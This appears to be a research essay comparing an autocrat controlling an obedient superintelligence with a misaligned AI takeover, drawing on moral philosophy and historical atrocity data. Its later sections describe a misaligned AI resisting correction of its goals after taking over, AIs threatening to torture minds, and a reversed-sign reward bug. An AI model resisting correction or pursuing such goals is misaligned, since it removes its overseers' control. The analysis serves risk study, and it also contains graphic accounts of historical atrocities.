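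A superintelligence could correct an autocrat's mistakes. It could also simulate him reflecting for millions of years from many starting points, then show him where each version of him ended up. But he might dislike those wiser selves and ignore them. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes avoiding this problem by giving most important decisions to AIs whose own values change in response to moral argument. An autocrat's obedient AI might understand ethics perfectly, but its conclusions would affect the world only if he adopted them.

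The optimist in the debate about secure power expects an autocrat to adopt many good values. According to *Extreme concentration of power over ASI*, rulers will probably refine their beliefs and therefore their values, since people do not usually stop themselves from changing their minds. A participant in the discussion of *Alignment to Evil* replied that a dictator might not stay psychologically human for long. He might merge his mind with the AI and remove the human tendency to revise one's values after hearing an abstract argument. He could also come to care about fewer beings over time, not more.

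Even a ruler who accepted the answer would have to devote resources to it. Abundance would make this a small sacrifice, and once he had satisfied his selfish wants, even a weak wish to do good might lead him to spend nearly everything left on doing good. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument, but they note that some selfish wants have no obvious limit. A ruler might want to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to himself. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6 per cent of the $800 billion that their $16 trillion in wealth would yield at a 5 per cent return.

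### The believer who wants to believe more

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition relies partly on what people wish they were like. Researchers writing about fanaticism object that a fanatic may wish to be more devout and less willing to doubt. If he thinks he already has God's final word, he would see any change of mind as a sin. Idealising his preferences by his own standards could therefore make him worse.

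Their example is the leader of a theocratic state who obtains a superintelligence in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and sponsored terrorists around the world. He has also let guards rape female prisoners before their executions, so that the women would be damned. An honest AI would have to convince him that his faith was false, that his enemies had been largely right and that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. The researchers ask whether an AI acting in his interests would put him through this. It might instead conclude that he would rather have the world altered to match his beliefs.

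They think many fanatics care more about vindicating their beliefs than about testing them. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister in 1995, apparently acted in part to make the Torah's predictions come true. A milder form of this attitude is common. In surveys, more than half of respondents in Iran and more than 90 per cent in Pakistan agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. About 20 per cent of people in Western societies do not think their beliefs need to depend on evidence. These answers suggest that many people would not welcome centuries of patient explanation, though they do not show how people would respond to it.

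The best reply comes from Habryka's 2026 essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. It uses CEV (coherent extrapolated volition) to mean a single person's idealised preferences. Habryka argues that people know true beliefs are extremely useful, so hardly anyone with an intact mind would choose to keep a false belief with major consequences. A ruler who wanted to punish unbelievers because God demanded it would no longer have a reason to do so once he learned that there was no such God. Habryka also thinks that fanaticism deep enough to survive full knowledge would usually keep a person from gaining power.

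History counts against that last claim. Hitler published his racial theories almost a decade before he took office, and Mao was dogmatic long before he won the civil war. Both understood power well enough to obtain it while remaining fanatical about other things. One of Habryka's readers also doubted that cruelty would disappear along with the belief that first justified it. A man who has always pictured a just world as one in which sinners suffer may still want that world after he stops believing in God.

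### Are other people's hearts like ours?

People who fear misaligned AI often argue that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that learned everything we care about except our dislike of boredom, and so gave us one perfect experience repeated forever. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks why the same reasoning would not apply to other people's values. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of the same bliss repeated forever. If they kept that view after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard a world they designed as almost worthless.

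The argument for fragility is that two similar sets of values agree in ordinary cases but recommend very different things at the extremes. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the region. For example, people who want to maximise happiness and people who want to minimise suffering support many of the same charities. With unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer to leave it empty. The argument applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith calls the hypothesis that human values would converge enough to escape the problem "convenient" and so far undefended.

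Carlsmith thinks many humans would do far better than an AI that turned the universe into paperclips, and he does not conclude that everyone else is as dangerous as a misaligned AI. Taken to its limit, the worry about differing values would mean trusting only your present self, because even reading a book might change your values slightly. He takes the comparison to show that much of the danger comes from letting any single agent control everything. We live with people whose values differ from ours partly because none of them can remake the world alone, whereas an autocrat with a superintelligence could.

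Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith cites, gives a reason to doubt that small differences in values are so destructive. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but a system that learns to draw faces from photographs does not usually leave out the nose. Its errors are smaller and more evenly spread. The differences between two people's values may likewise be more like the differences between two faces than like a missing nose. This makes the autocrat less frightening, but it could also make an AI that learned its values from human writing less frightening.

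Habryka allows that humans' values might diverge widely as they reflect, but he expects most of the values they reached to be good. He argues that Putin has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty, and would probably want a world full of flourishing beings, even if they were his own copies or descendants. Habryka thinks that competition for high office selects much more strongly for competence than for evil, and guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. He concludes that Putin's idealised values would produce a much better future than those of a typical animal or a current AI model left to itself.

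Habryka's readers objected that a selfish ruler might care only about his own court and store the rest of the universe's resources to prolong his life. There would then be no vast happy civilisation to outweigh whatever he did to the people around him. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children and wants them to have children too, so their descendants would eventually fill the universe. Another reader still thought a future controlled by Putin would be worse than extinction, because the bad versions of it could be so bad.

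The argument also depends on what kind of AI the engineers build. Habryka describes an AI that serves a Putin who has become wiser, learned every relevant fact and stopped worrying about losing power. An intent-aligned AI would obey Putin as he is, so even if his idealised values were good, they would make no difference unless he chose to reflect.

### Trade between people with different values

People might reach a very good future without agreeing about what is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society of environmentalists, who want to preserve natural ecosystems, and utilitarians, who want to create as much happiness as possible. The environmentalists could keep the Earth while the utilitarians settled distant galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Philosophers call such bargains moral trade. Superintelligence could make them easier by finding deals and enforcing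 contracts.

Trade lets a small minority have a large influence. If most people cared little about digital minds but could treat them well with little sacrifice, a few people who cared a great deal could pay the rest to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this the most likely route to a nearly ideal future, and think it might work even if only one person in a million both reached the right values and wanted to act on them. Among eight billion people with some wealth and freedom, that would be 8,000 people.

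Under one ruler, nobody else has much to trade with. If a fraction p of people would reach the right values and act on them, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen powerful people would do so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each ruler has a 1 per cent chance of reaching good values through reflection, the chance that at least one does is 1 per cent with a single ruler, about 7 per cent with a committee of seven and more than 99.9 per cent with a thousand independent powers. An autocrat could still let his subjects own property and bargain with him, but if he could take whatever they had, they would keep it only for as long as he wished.

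Trade would not always succeed among many powers either. It works best when the parties want different things. Two groups that worship different gods and each want the whole universe for their own have little to offer each other. Parties could also bargain by making threats. Someone who did not care about animals could threaten to torment them unless people who cared about animals gave up their resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if people carried out even a small share of such threats, the harm could cancel much or all of the good in the future.

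A single ruler would have no human rivals to threaten him, which is the strongest point in his favour here. If he was unsure which moral view was right, he could also divide resources among several, which would give him some of the benefits of trade on his own. Both advantages require a ruler who would not choose to commit the cruelties that rivals might have threatened, and who admits that he might be wrong.

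### How much of the best future would survive?

MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would on average have less than 1 per cent of the value it could have. The arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise that estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. The estimate excludes futures of extreme suffering, which could lower it considerably, and includes futures in which many groups share power. Since he and Moorhouse count concentrated power as an obstacle to trade, their reasoning implies a lower figure for a future under one ruler, though they do not estimate it.

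If the best possible future is unimaginably good, a future 5 per cent as good might still be far better than the world today. But the estimate affects how much anyone should give up to avoid extinction. Forethought's *Better Futures* uses the example of a chance of survival above 80 per cent and a surviving future less than 10 per cent as good as it could be. At exactly those figures, the expected value is 8 per cent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, while making the surviving future twice as good would raise it to 16 per cent. If the only way to guarantee survival were to give one man all the power, his future would have to be at least 8 per cent as good as the best possible one to match the expected value of not doing so.

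Moral convergence would favour the autocrat over a misaligned AI only if reflection led humans, but not the AI, to the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is less likely than people assume. Shared human instincts are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow set of values, so convergence would have to come from something about the world itself, such as the nature of good experiences or the strength of the right arguments. That might lead other minds to the same values too. One defender of moral convergence guessed that there was a 40 per cent chance that humans would not converge, 15 per cent that only humans would, and 45 per cent that some non-human minds would join them.

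Suppose that a future controlled by either a ruler or an AI would be worth 100 if the one in control converged on good values, and that otherwise the ruler's would be worth 20 and the AI's 0. If both reflected and acted on the result, the defender's guesses would make the ruler's future worth 68 on average. If the guess about non-human minds applied to the AI, its future would be worth 45 on average, and the ruler's advantage would be 23, only 3 more than if neither could converge. If that guess did not apply and the AI never converged, the ruler's advantage would be 68. The defender thought the non-human minds that converged might mostly be ones that had evolved in societies as ours did, which would exclude a trained AI.

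## What past state atrocities show

What past rulers did with great power matters more if an autocrat might never come to hold good values through reflection. Those rulers killed enormous numbers of people for different reasons, and a superintelligence would remove only some of those reasons. Better information could prevent a famine that a ruler causes because he believes false harvest reports, but it would only help a ruler who starves a province out of hatred to find the people he wants to kill.

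### The dead since 1800

*Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and colleagues, lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst killed 181 million, an average of about 18 million each, while the other 106 killed an average of 0.8 million. Lessons drawn from the total are therefore mostly about a few regimes and wars.

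The essay attributes 153 million deaths to totalitarian regimes, 76 million to other authoritarian regimes and less than 3 per cent to democracies. Its percentages are shares of the 253 million people killed in events with more than 500,000 deaths, because it sorts only those events by who was responsible. The totalitarian share is 60 per cent of that total, or 58 per cent of the full 266 million. The remaining 24 million of the 253 million deaths are attributed to democracies and to rebels and other groups outside government.

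These shares are easier to interpret if we know how many people lived under each kind of rule, and for how long. Mao's China had about 700 million people for 27 years, or 19 billion years of human life. Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany together add about 5 billion years. All people together have lived roughly 600 billion years since 1800, so the three regimes account for about 4 per cent of that time, yet they did most of the killing that the essay attributes to totalitarian rule.

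Even so, all 116 events together killed far fewer people than extinction would, about 3 per cent of the number alive today. At the average rate since 1800, such events would take some 7,000 years to kill as many people as an AI that wiped out humanity. If death were the only harm, an autocrat would have to kill much faster than his predecessors, or rule for a very long time, to do as much damage.

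### What the count leaves out

Althaus and his co-authors count only intentional killing. They leave out unplanned famines, including those in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the one that followed the Great Leap Forward, which they say killed about 30 million. But they include the Holodomor, the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse to crush independence movements. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Holodomor and Mao's Famine* (2017), a summary of three histories, gives 3.9 million deaths in Ukraine and about 36 million in China, nearly all of them in the countryside. The state took grain from hungry villages in both cases, so whether to count one famine and not the other depends on what Stalin and Mao intended.

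The rule is looser for the nineteenth century, when records were poor. The figures for two Chinese civil wars, the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt, and for the Congo Free State include deaths from hunger and disease. The authors estimate that violence directly caused only about half the deaths in the two wars. They also leave out the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people, because most of those deaths came before 1800.

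Adding the famines of British India and the Great Leap Forward would hardly change the totalitarian share, which would be about 59 per cent. But if we call Victorian Britain a democracy, the democratic share would rise from under 3 per cent to between 8 and 12 per cent. Counting the famines this way weakens the claim that democracies have killed almost nobody much more than the claim that totalitarian regimes have been the worst killers.

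Motives are harder to classify than regimes. The essay attributes 174 million deaths to fanatical actors and 40 million to non-fanatical ones, leaving 39 million in neither group, presumably because the motives were mixed. It names fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities, all but the First World War and the Congo. Adjusting the death tolls for world population would add the Napoleonic Wars to the ten and probably reduce the eight to seven.

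Some readers objected that *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* was too kind to liberal states. One, an Indonesian sociologist, pointed to the massacres of 1965 and 1966, in which between 500,000 and 1 million people died in an anti-communist purge that Western governments encouraged and supplied with intelligence. One of the paper's authors blamed fanatical anti-communism and said that liberal democracies had betrayed their own principles. Other readers replied that communists excuse Stalin in the same way. The author answered that the CIA had to hide such operations from Congress and the public, whereas a one-party state removes such checks by design. This is a good reason to expect democracies to kill less, but it does not show that their killings abroad are unrelated to their beliefs. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) treats the Allied bombing of German and Japanese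 cities as one of its four main cases.

### Rummel's estimates and their critics

The best-known earlier count is by the political scientist R. J. Rummel, who used "democide" to mean murder by government. The term is broader than genocide because it also covers people killed for their politics. *Death by Government* (Rummel, 1994) put the twentieth-century total at 169 million deaths, including 62 million in the Soviet Union.

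Rummel later raised his world total from 174 million to 262 million, as his website *20th Century Democide* explains. He added 38 million deaths from Mao's famine, which he had previously counted as zero, and 50 million from colonial rule, previously under 1 million. According to *Communist Body Count*, a biography of Mao convinced him that the government was directly responsible for the famine, so he added those 38 million because he had reconsidered who was to blame, not because more deaths had been discovered.

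Critics object that Rummel built his totals from published accounts of very uneven quality, many written before the Soviet archives opened. His own lowest and highest plausible figures for Soviet killings were nearly 98 million apart, which is more than his estimate itself. *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) gives his figures for individual rulers, with more than 42 million deaths under Stalin and nearly 21 million under Hitler. The historian Timothy Snyder, who could use the archives, reversed that ranking. He estimated that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about 6 million civilians and Hitler's about 11 million. Including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps raises the figures to about 9 million and 12 million.

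ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* reports that some people would put Mao well ahead of Hitler and Stalin, but that depends on how much of China's famine one blames on him. Leader Maynard gives a range of 80 million to 200 million for all mass killings of civilians since 1900. These totals are too uncertain to support fine comparisons between tyrants, but Rummel and Althaus agree that a small number of dictatorships did most of the killing.

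### The Great Leap Forward

Explanations of these disasters often cite error, fear of rivals, greed and ideology. The Great Leap Forward is the leading example of error. From 1958 the party moved peasants into communes and ordered them to plant seedlings too close together and to kill sparrows, which turned out to protect crops by eating insects. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the state then took grain based on their inflated figures.

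Fear and ideology kept the error going. China was still exporting grain when its death rate peaked in 1960, the year after Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai for criticising the campaign. Officials accused starving peasants of hiding food and beat them to find it. According to Frank Dikötter's research, which Econlib describes, at least 45 million people died, 2 to 3 million of them from torture or summary execution. In one Hunan village, a local boss forced a man to bury his son alive because the boy had stolen a handful of grain.

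By Dikötter's figures, direct violence caused 4 to 7 per cent of the deaths. Hunger, overwork and disease caused most of the rest, which supports the view that better information could have saved most of the victims. Mao could dismiss Peng as a rival, but he would have found it harder to dismiss an AI with no ambitions of its own. Its advice would have helped, though, only if he cared more about feeding peasants than about continuing his campaign. Direct violence alone still killed about as many people as Rummel attributes to Pol Pot.

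### Stalin's purges

Fear of rivals is clearer in the Soviet Great Terror of 1937 and 1938. Moscow gave each region quotas for arrests and executions, and many local police chiefs asked for larger ones. Interrogators tortured prisoners until they confessed to plots that did not exist. Police recorded about 680,000 executions in those two years. Stalin wanted to destroy anyone who might help an invader but, as Leader Maynard notes, he purged so many officers that the Red Army was desperately weak when Germany attacked in 1941.

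An honest AI could have told Stalin that nearly all these people were innocent of treason. If he cared only about treason, most of them would have lived. But in a toast in November 1937 he promised to destroy anyone who threatened the unity of the state, even in thought, together with their families. An AI that could infer private doubts might have found many millions of people who met that description. Stalin would then have killed people who did have such doubts instead of random victims, and perhaps killed more people overall.

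Leader Maynard argues that this mixture of fear and ideology is typical. He describes mass killing as ordinary security politics radicalised by extreme beliefs, and rejects the common picture of mass killers as utopians who abandon practical concerns. In 1915, for example, the Ottoman government feared that Armenians would side with Russia. Most Armenians had not done so, and other empires with similar fears about minorities did not try to annihilate those groups. The war made Ottoman leaders afraid, and their beliefs about Armenians made genocide seem to them a sensible response.

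He lists six ideas that make such killing seem justified: the victims are dangerous, they are guilty of serious crimes, they do not belong to the community, killing them is brave and dutiful, it will bring great benefits, and there is no alternative. A superintelligence could refute the claims about danger, benefits and alternatives if the ruler cared about evidence. It could also refute many accusations of crime, but not a ruler's belief that apostasy or disloyal thoughts are crimes. Facts alone also could not make him regard a despised group as part of his community.

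### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo as his private possession from 1885 to 1908. Greed explains most of what happened there. His agents earned bonuses for the rubber they collected, and their soldiers held women hostage until the men of their village brought in its quota. Soldiers had to show that they had not wasted ammunition, so they often cut off the right hands of the people they shot, and sometimes of living people. Nobody had taken a census, so estimates of the deaths range from about 1 million to more than 10 million.

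Ignorance is a poor excuse for Leopold's later rule of the Congo. A British consul documented the abuses in 1904, and a commission Leopold had appointed confirmed many of them in 1905. He kept the colony until Belgium took it from him. Material abundance would probably have restrained him more than information about the abuses did, because he wanted rubber.

An obedient superintelligence would help most in this case, but it would not remove the indifference that allowed Leopold to profit from people he never met. A ruler who no longer needed rubber might instead want digital minds to do computing, and might treat them as carelessly as Leopold treated his labourers.

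### Would malice be all that remained?

The optimist in the debate about secure power blames most suffering under past dictators on incompetence, ignorance and greed. He suggests that famines from bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. One of his examples is the "Ryazan miracle", in which a Soviet regional chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. The chief slaughtered so many animals to do it that he crippled production in later years, and he killed himself in disgrace.

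The ten-to-one ratio holds for the Great Leap Forward if we compare deaths by violence with all other deaths, but it does not hold for the whole period. The Great Leap Forward and the famines of British India together killed between 55 and 75 million people, depending on the estimate, compared with 253 million in the larger atrocities and wars that Althaus and his colleagues classify as intentional. Other famines would have to add more than 2 billion deaths to make the first figure ten times the second.

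If a superintelligence had prevented both famines and every killing that the essay calls non-fanatical, the 174 million deaths that the essay attributes to fanatical actors would remain. Those are more than half of the combined total. That figure probably overstates the effect of ideology, because fanatical regimes also killed out of fear, greed and ordinary military calculation. But even if only half of those 174 million deaths needed a fanatical motive, error and greed would not explain 87 million of them.

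Althaus and colleagues exclude accidental famine because they want to predict what powerful people will do with better technology. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen greatly since 1800 as people have learned to prevent them. Advanced technology should reduce accidental harm further, but it would make deliberate harm easier, so the intentions of past killers are a better guide to the future than their mistakes. One critic called it circular to select intentional deaths and then find that fanatics caused them. An author replied that people also kill intentionally for land, money or strategic advantage, so the result was not inevitable.

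Another reader gave a better reason to doubt the exclusion. People who like wild nature may preserve it for its beauty, and so preserve an immense amount of animal suffering that they do not want. The reply was that such people, unlike someone who wants his victims to suffer, would probably accept a way to keep the landscape and remove the suffering. That is true of people willing to consider the offer, but a ruler who never thinks about the animals might not ask his AI to look for such a solution. The harm could then persist without malice or a lack of knowledge.

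Leader Maynard's account of the scholarly dispute makes it possible to say what each theory of mass killing would predict for a ruler with a superintelligence:

| Main explanation of mass killing | What an obedient superintelligence would change |
|---|---|
| It is a useful strategy for holding power or winning wars | The ruler would have safer and cheaper ways to do both |
| Orders, routine and peer pressure make people take part | Machines would replace the people, but someone would still give the order |
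| Ideology decides who seems dangerous or guilty | False beliefs about danger might disappear, but judgements of guilt might not |

The first theory is the most hopeful for the ruler's subjects, and the third is the least hopeful. Leader Maynard combines all three, but he thinks a leader's ideology largely determines whether a crisis ends in mass killing. If he is right, wealth and security would prevent many of the crises that can lead to mass killing, and the outcome of the others would depend largely on what the ruler believed.

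A critic of the fanaticism essay blamed large imbalances of power instead. He argued that the Mongols and the European colonists did terrible things because their victims could not resist, and that ideology only sometimes contributed. The reply was that the United States had an enormous military advantage between about 1990 and 2015, yet the period was unusually peaceful. But American presidents still faced elections, courts and nuclear-armed rivals. An autocrat with a decisive advantage would face none of those restraints, and far less risk of retaliation than the Mongols did.

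### Harm that leaves few bodies

Death tolls are a poor measure of the harm done by some of the worst governments. In the first years of the Cultural Revolution, between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died, mostly at the hands of the authorities, but between 22 and 30 million suffered some form of political persecution. There were roughly twenty victims for every death, and a list of atrocities would miss most of them.

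North Korea is a starker example. Althaus and his co-authors attribute only a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades to its government, while most of its 26 million people live in poverty and fear. A United Nations commission of inquiry reported in 2014 that the state held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners in four large camps, often along with relatives who had done nothing wrong. The commission found that officials had committed crimes against humanity, including murder, enslavement, torture and rape. The government refused to let the investigators in, so they relied on satellite images, public testimony from more than 80 witnesses and over 240 confidential interviews.

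A superintelligence that ended North Korea's poverty could also make the country's prison camps more efficient. If the regime cured its prisoners' illnesses but kept them locked up, fewer would die, and they would be held for longer. With good enough medicine, the regime might be able to punish them forever.

In Xinjiang, a much richer and better-informed state has persecuted people without killing them on a comparable scale. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China had arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019. It found the allegations of torture credible and said the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. It also found signs that officials had forced sterilisation and contraception on women. By China's own statistics, the region's birth rate fell by almost half in those two years. The Chinese government says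 the facilities were vocational training centres and that it aimed to prevent terrorism. The UN office based its findings on Chinese documents and 40 interviews, and it could not establish how many people had passed through the camps.

Xinjiang is relevant to the argument about error because the authorities had unusually good information. They used cameras, checkpoints and phone data to decide whom to investigate, and officials treated ordinary religious behaviour, such as wearing a veil or a long beard, as a sign of extremism. More accurate surveillance would not have helped someone who was devout. The Communist Party feared separatism, and a government without that fear might have left Uyghurs alone. But the party also wanted to remake Uyghur culture, and greater security would not remove that aim.

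### Rulers who needed human help

A list of 116 events overstates the size of the historical sample because some of the events are related. Three of the ten worst come from the Second World War, and Mao modeled much of his system on Stalin's. We have perhaps five or six independent cases of killing on the largest scale, and none involved a prosperous ruler with an honest superintelligence. These cases show what some rulers wanted to do, but we cannot use them to estimate how many future rulers would want the same.

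The perpetrators of past atrocities also depended on their victims and on one another. During the Second World War, German factories kept some Jewish workers alive for a time because the factories needed their labour. An autocrat with an automated economy would not have this reason to spare anyone.

The autocrat would not need human executioners either, because obedient machines could kill without distress. Leader Maynard finds that mass killing usually requires the support or acquiescence of large parts of a society for months or years, and that only a small minority of perpetrators kill because they would otherwise die themselves. Ordinary people have therefore been easier to recruit than we might hope, but recruiting them took time and propaganda, and many found the killing hard to bear. In 1941 Heinrich Himmler's officers turned to gas vans partly because shooting women and children was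 distressing their men.

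## Which future carries more risk of extreme suffering

Death limited what past tyrants could do to their victims, but it might not limit a ruler who could prolong lives or copy minds. A future in which enough minds led lives worse than not existing, whether under such a ruler or under a misaligned AI, would be worse than one in which everyone had died.

Researchers disagree about how likely extreme suffering is. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that suffering risks are comparable to human extinction in both severity and probability. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni thinks the worst suffering risks are much less likely than extinction.

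### Why small probabilities matter

Even a small chance of such a future can decide the comparison between an autocrat and a misaligned AI. On the scale used earlier, extinction is worth 0 and an ordinary autocracy 20. Suppose that a future of mass torment is worth −D, that the autocrat has a chance a of causing it, and that a misaligned AI, which otherwise leaves nothing of value, has a chance m. The autocrat's future is better only if

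20(1 − a) − aD > −mD.

When D is large, this is roughly a − m < 20 / D. If D is 1,000, the autocrat's future is better unless he is at least 2 percentage points more likely than the AI to cause mass torment. If D is a million, a difference of 1 in 50,000 is enough to make his future worse.

Nobody can estimate either chance that precisely. Many people also distrust arguments in which a tiny probability outweighs everything likely to happen. They could reasonably ignore a difference so small that they cannot tell which future is riskier, but a difference of several percentage points is harder to ignore.

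### How an autocrat could cause it

A vengeful ruler could cause extreme suffering by ordering it. Most people believe to some extent that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if this does nobody any good, a view called retributivism. But they usually want to punish only a few serious criminals, and not forever. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanaticism can remove both limits, because fanatics consider many more people guilty and think them beyond redemption. A ruler who condemned 1 per cent of the people now alive would have about 80 million victims, and could have more if he made digital copies of them.

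A religious fanatic might try to build the hell that his scriptures describe. No serious theologian is known to have advocated this, and most believers would call it blasphemy. But some believers try to make prophecies come true. The jihadist group ISIS wasted resources on Dabiq, a town of little military value, because a prophecy placed an apocalyptic battle there. An AI that was too eager to please might even build a hell without being ordered to. If the ruler expected an afterlife in which the saved watch the damned suffer, as Thomas Aquinas taught, the AI might try to give him that afterlife by providing people to be tormented while he watched.

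Secular regimes could punish traitors in the same way. Their supporters might compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments, until anyone who proposed only executing traitors would be suspected of treason. This danger is greatest while the ruler still needs his supporters, because he could ignore their demands once machines did everything for him.

A sadist would want suffering for his own enjoyment, but he might not want very much of it, because selfish desires are generally easier to satisfy than moral ones. A fanatic who saw punishment as justice might not stop until everyone he considered guilty had suffered.

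Many more minds could suffer under a ruler who wished them no harm. People killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, by DiGiovanni's figures, though hardly anyone who ate them wanted them to suffer. A ruler might use digital minds just as carelessly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* suggests that robots that avoid danger and notice when a task is going wrong might feel something like fear and stress. Engineers could perhaps design workers that felt neither, but only if the ruler cared enough to ask for them.

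Wealth would not necessarily lead an autocrat to prevent suffering. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* points out that atrocities continue today despite great abundance, and that past societies did not recognise the atrocities they committed. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026) warns that an AI faithful to our present values might expand factory farming and make it permanent.

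If several powers survived, a ruthless one might extort resources from its rivals by threatening to torture digital minds or animals they cared about. Even if it did not enjoy cruelty, it might torture some of them, because rivals would stop believing its threats if it never carried one out. It might even change its own values so that it wanted suffering, to make its threats more convincing.

Fanatics would be especially hard to bargain with, because their enemies tend to believe their threats but not their promises. Someone who thinks you are evil may well hurt you if you refuse his demands, but you can't be confident that he will leave you alone if you accept them. A single world autocrat would have no rivals on Earth, so he would face this problem only if he met aliens.

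### How a misaligned AI could cause it

An AI whose only goal was to build factories could still cause suffering in its research. For example, it might study how alien civilisations behave, in case it met one. Some systems are so complex that the only way to predict them accurately is to simulate them in detail, so the AI might simulate planets of animals and people. If those creatures could feel, they might suffer from hunger and violence as real ones do, and the AI would have no reason to prevent it.

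Building factories might require few conscious workers once the AI had settled on a design. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that a superintelligence might do without consciousness, because people mainly need consciousness for new and difficult tasks, and few tasks would be new or difficult for a superintelligence. If she is right, a galaxy of factories could contain very little suffering.

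War between AIs could cause more extreme suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes reducing conflict involving powerful AI systems as the Center's main research topic. But two AIs that cared only about factories would threaten each other's factories. Threatening to torture minds would be useful only against an opponent that cared about minds, such as a human government or an AI with some human values. This danger would also mostly disappear once one AI had defeated all the others.

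In a near miss, developers give an AI almost the right values, but the small error has terrible results. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives two examples. In one, a stray minus sign in an otherwise perfect formula for what people value makes the AI pursue the opposite, and it fills the galaxies it can reach with torment. In the other, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, and the AI creates slightly abnormal minds that suffer from severe depression or psychosis.

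A misplaced minus sign could plausibly reverse an AI's goal. In 2019 a programming error at OpenAI reversed the reward for a small language model. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Engineers could guard against such errors by having separate teams specify the AI's goal and compare the results, but an AI that had already taken over would not let anyone correct its goal.

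Reducing Suffering also uses a rough calculation to show why near misses might matter even if they are rare. Suppose that a typical future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that hated suffering could prevent at most that millionth, but if the sign of its goal were reversed so that it sought suffering, it would create a million times as much. If the chance of a reversal exceeded one in a million, teaching the AI to hate suffering would do more harm than good on average. The essay does not conclude that people should stop trying to teach AI this goal. Modern AIs also do not have a single formula whose sign could flip.

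The danger of a near miss rises and then falls as alignment improves. An AI with random goals would have no reason to create anything like a person, and one with exactly the right values would look after the people it created. The danger is greatest in between, when developers can teach an AI roughly what people value but cannot keep control of it. If an autocrat's obedient AI created miserable minds by mistake, he could order it to stop, so near misses mainly add to the risk of the misaligned future. Even in that future, an AI with nearly human values might retain enough of them to avoid causing the worst suffering.

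### Who would have to want the suffering?

Only some of these dangers require anyone to want suffering:

| Cause | Does anyone have to want suffering? |
|---|---|
| Punishment | Yes, as justice |
| Sadism | Yes, for enjoyment |
| Threats | No, but someone must be willing to inflict it |
| Digital labour, research and simulation | No |
| Near miss | No |

Someone who wants his victims to suffer can make each of them suffer much more than they would by accident. Carelessness is probably more common, though, and could affect many more minds. To compare the two, let p be the chance that a cause operates, s the share of resources it uses and i the suffering it produces per unit of resources. The expected suffering is then

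p × s × i.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a careless AI will use a tenth of its resources on minds that suffer, and that the intensity of their suffering, i, is 1. The expected suffering is 0.02. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that a ruler will use a thousandth of his resources to torment people. If i is 1,000 for his victims, the expected suffering is 0.01, half as much as from the AI. If i is 10,000, it is 0.1, five times as much as from the AI. These numbers are invented, but they show that the answer depends on how much worse deliberate torture would be.

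### How many people would create a hell?

The wish to punish people forever may be fairly common. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports an online survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers analysed the answers of 1,084 respondents who had passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, given a plausible age, and given roughly compatible answers about what share of humanity deserved great happiness and what share deserved endless pain.

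Respondents rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale, including that we should create a hell for evil people if there isn't one already. The researchers counted respondents as consistent only if they rated this statement at least 5, answered "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

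Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. For the statement that they would create a system of eternal pain themselves, the figures were only slightly lower, at 7 to 11 per cent in the first group of countries and 16 to 23 per cent in the second. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, so religious belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

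People who wanted to create a hell also tended to score higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on several questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These links are modest, since even a correlation of 0.37 means that one answer accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in the other.

The researchers discarded about two thirds of the sample, including 87 per cent of the Pakistani sample. They reply that a stricter sample of 748 people gave similar, though somewhat less punitive, results. One of them added that the share of consistent respondents also held up when they put back everyone who failed the checks. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain most of the result. Someone answering at random would have about a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", so they would meet all three conditions only about 4 per cent of the time.

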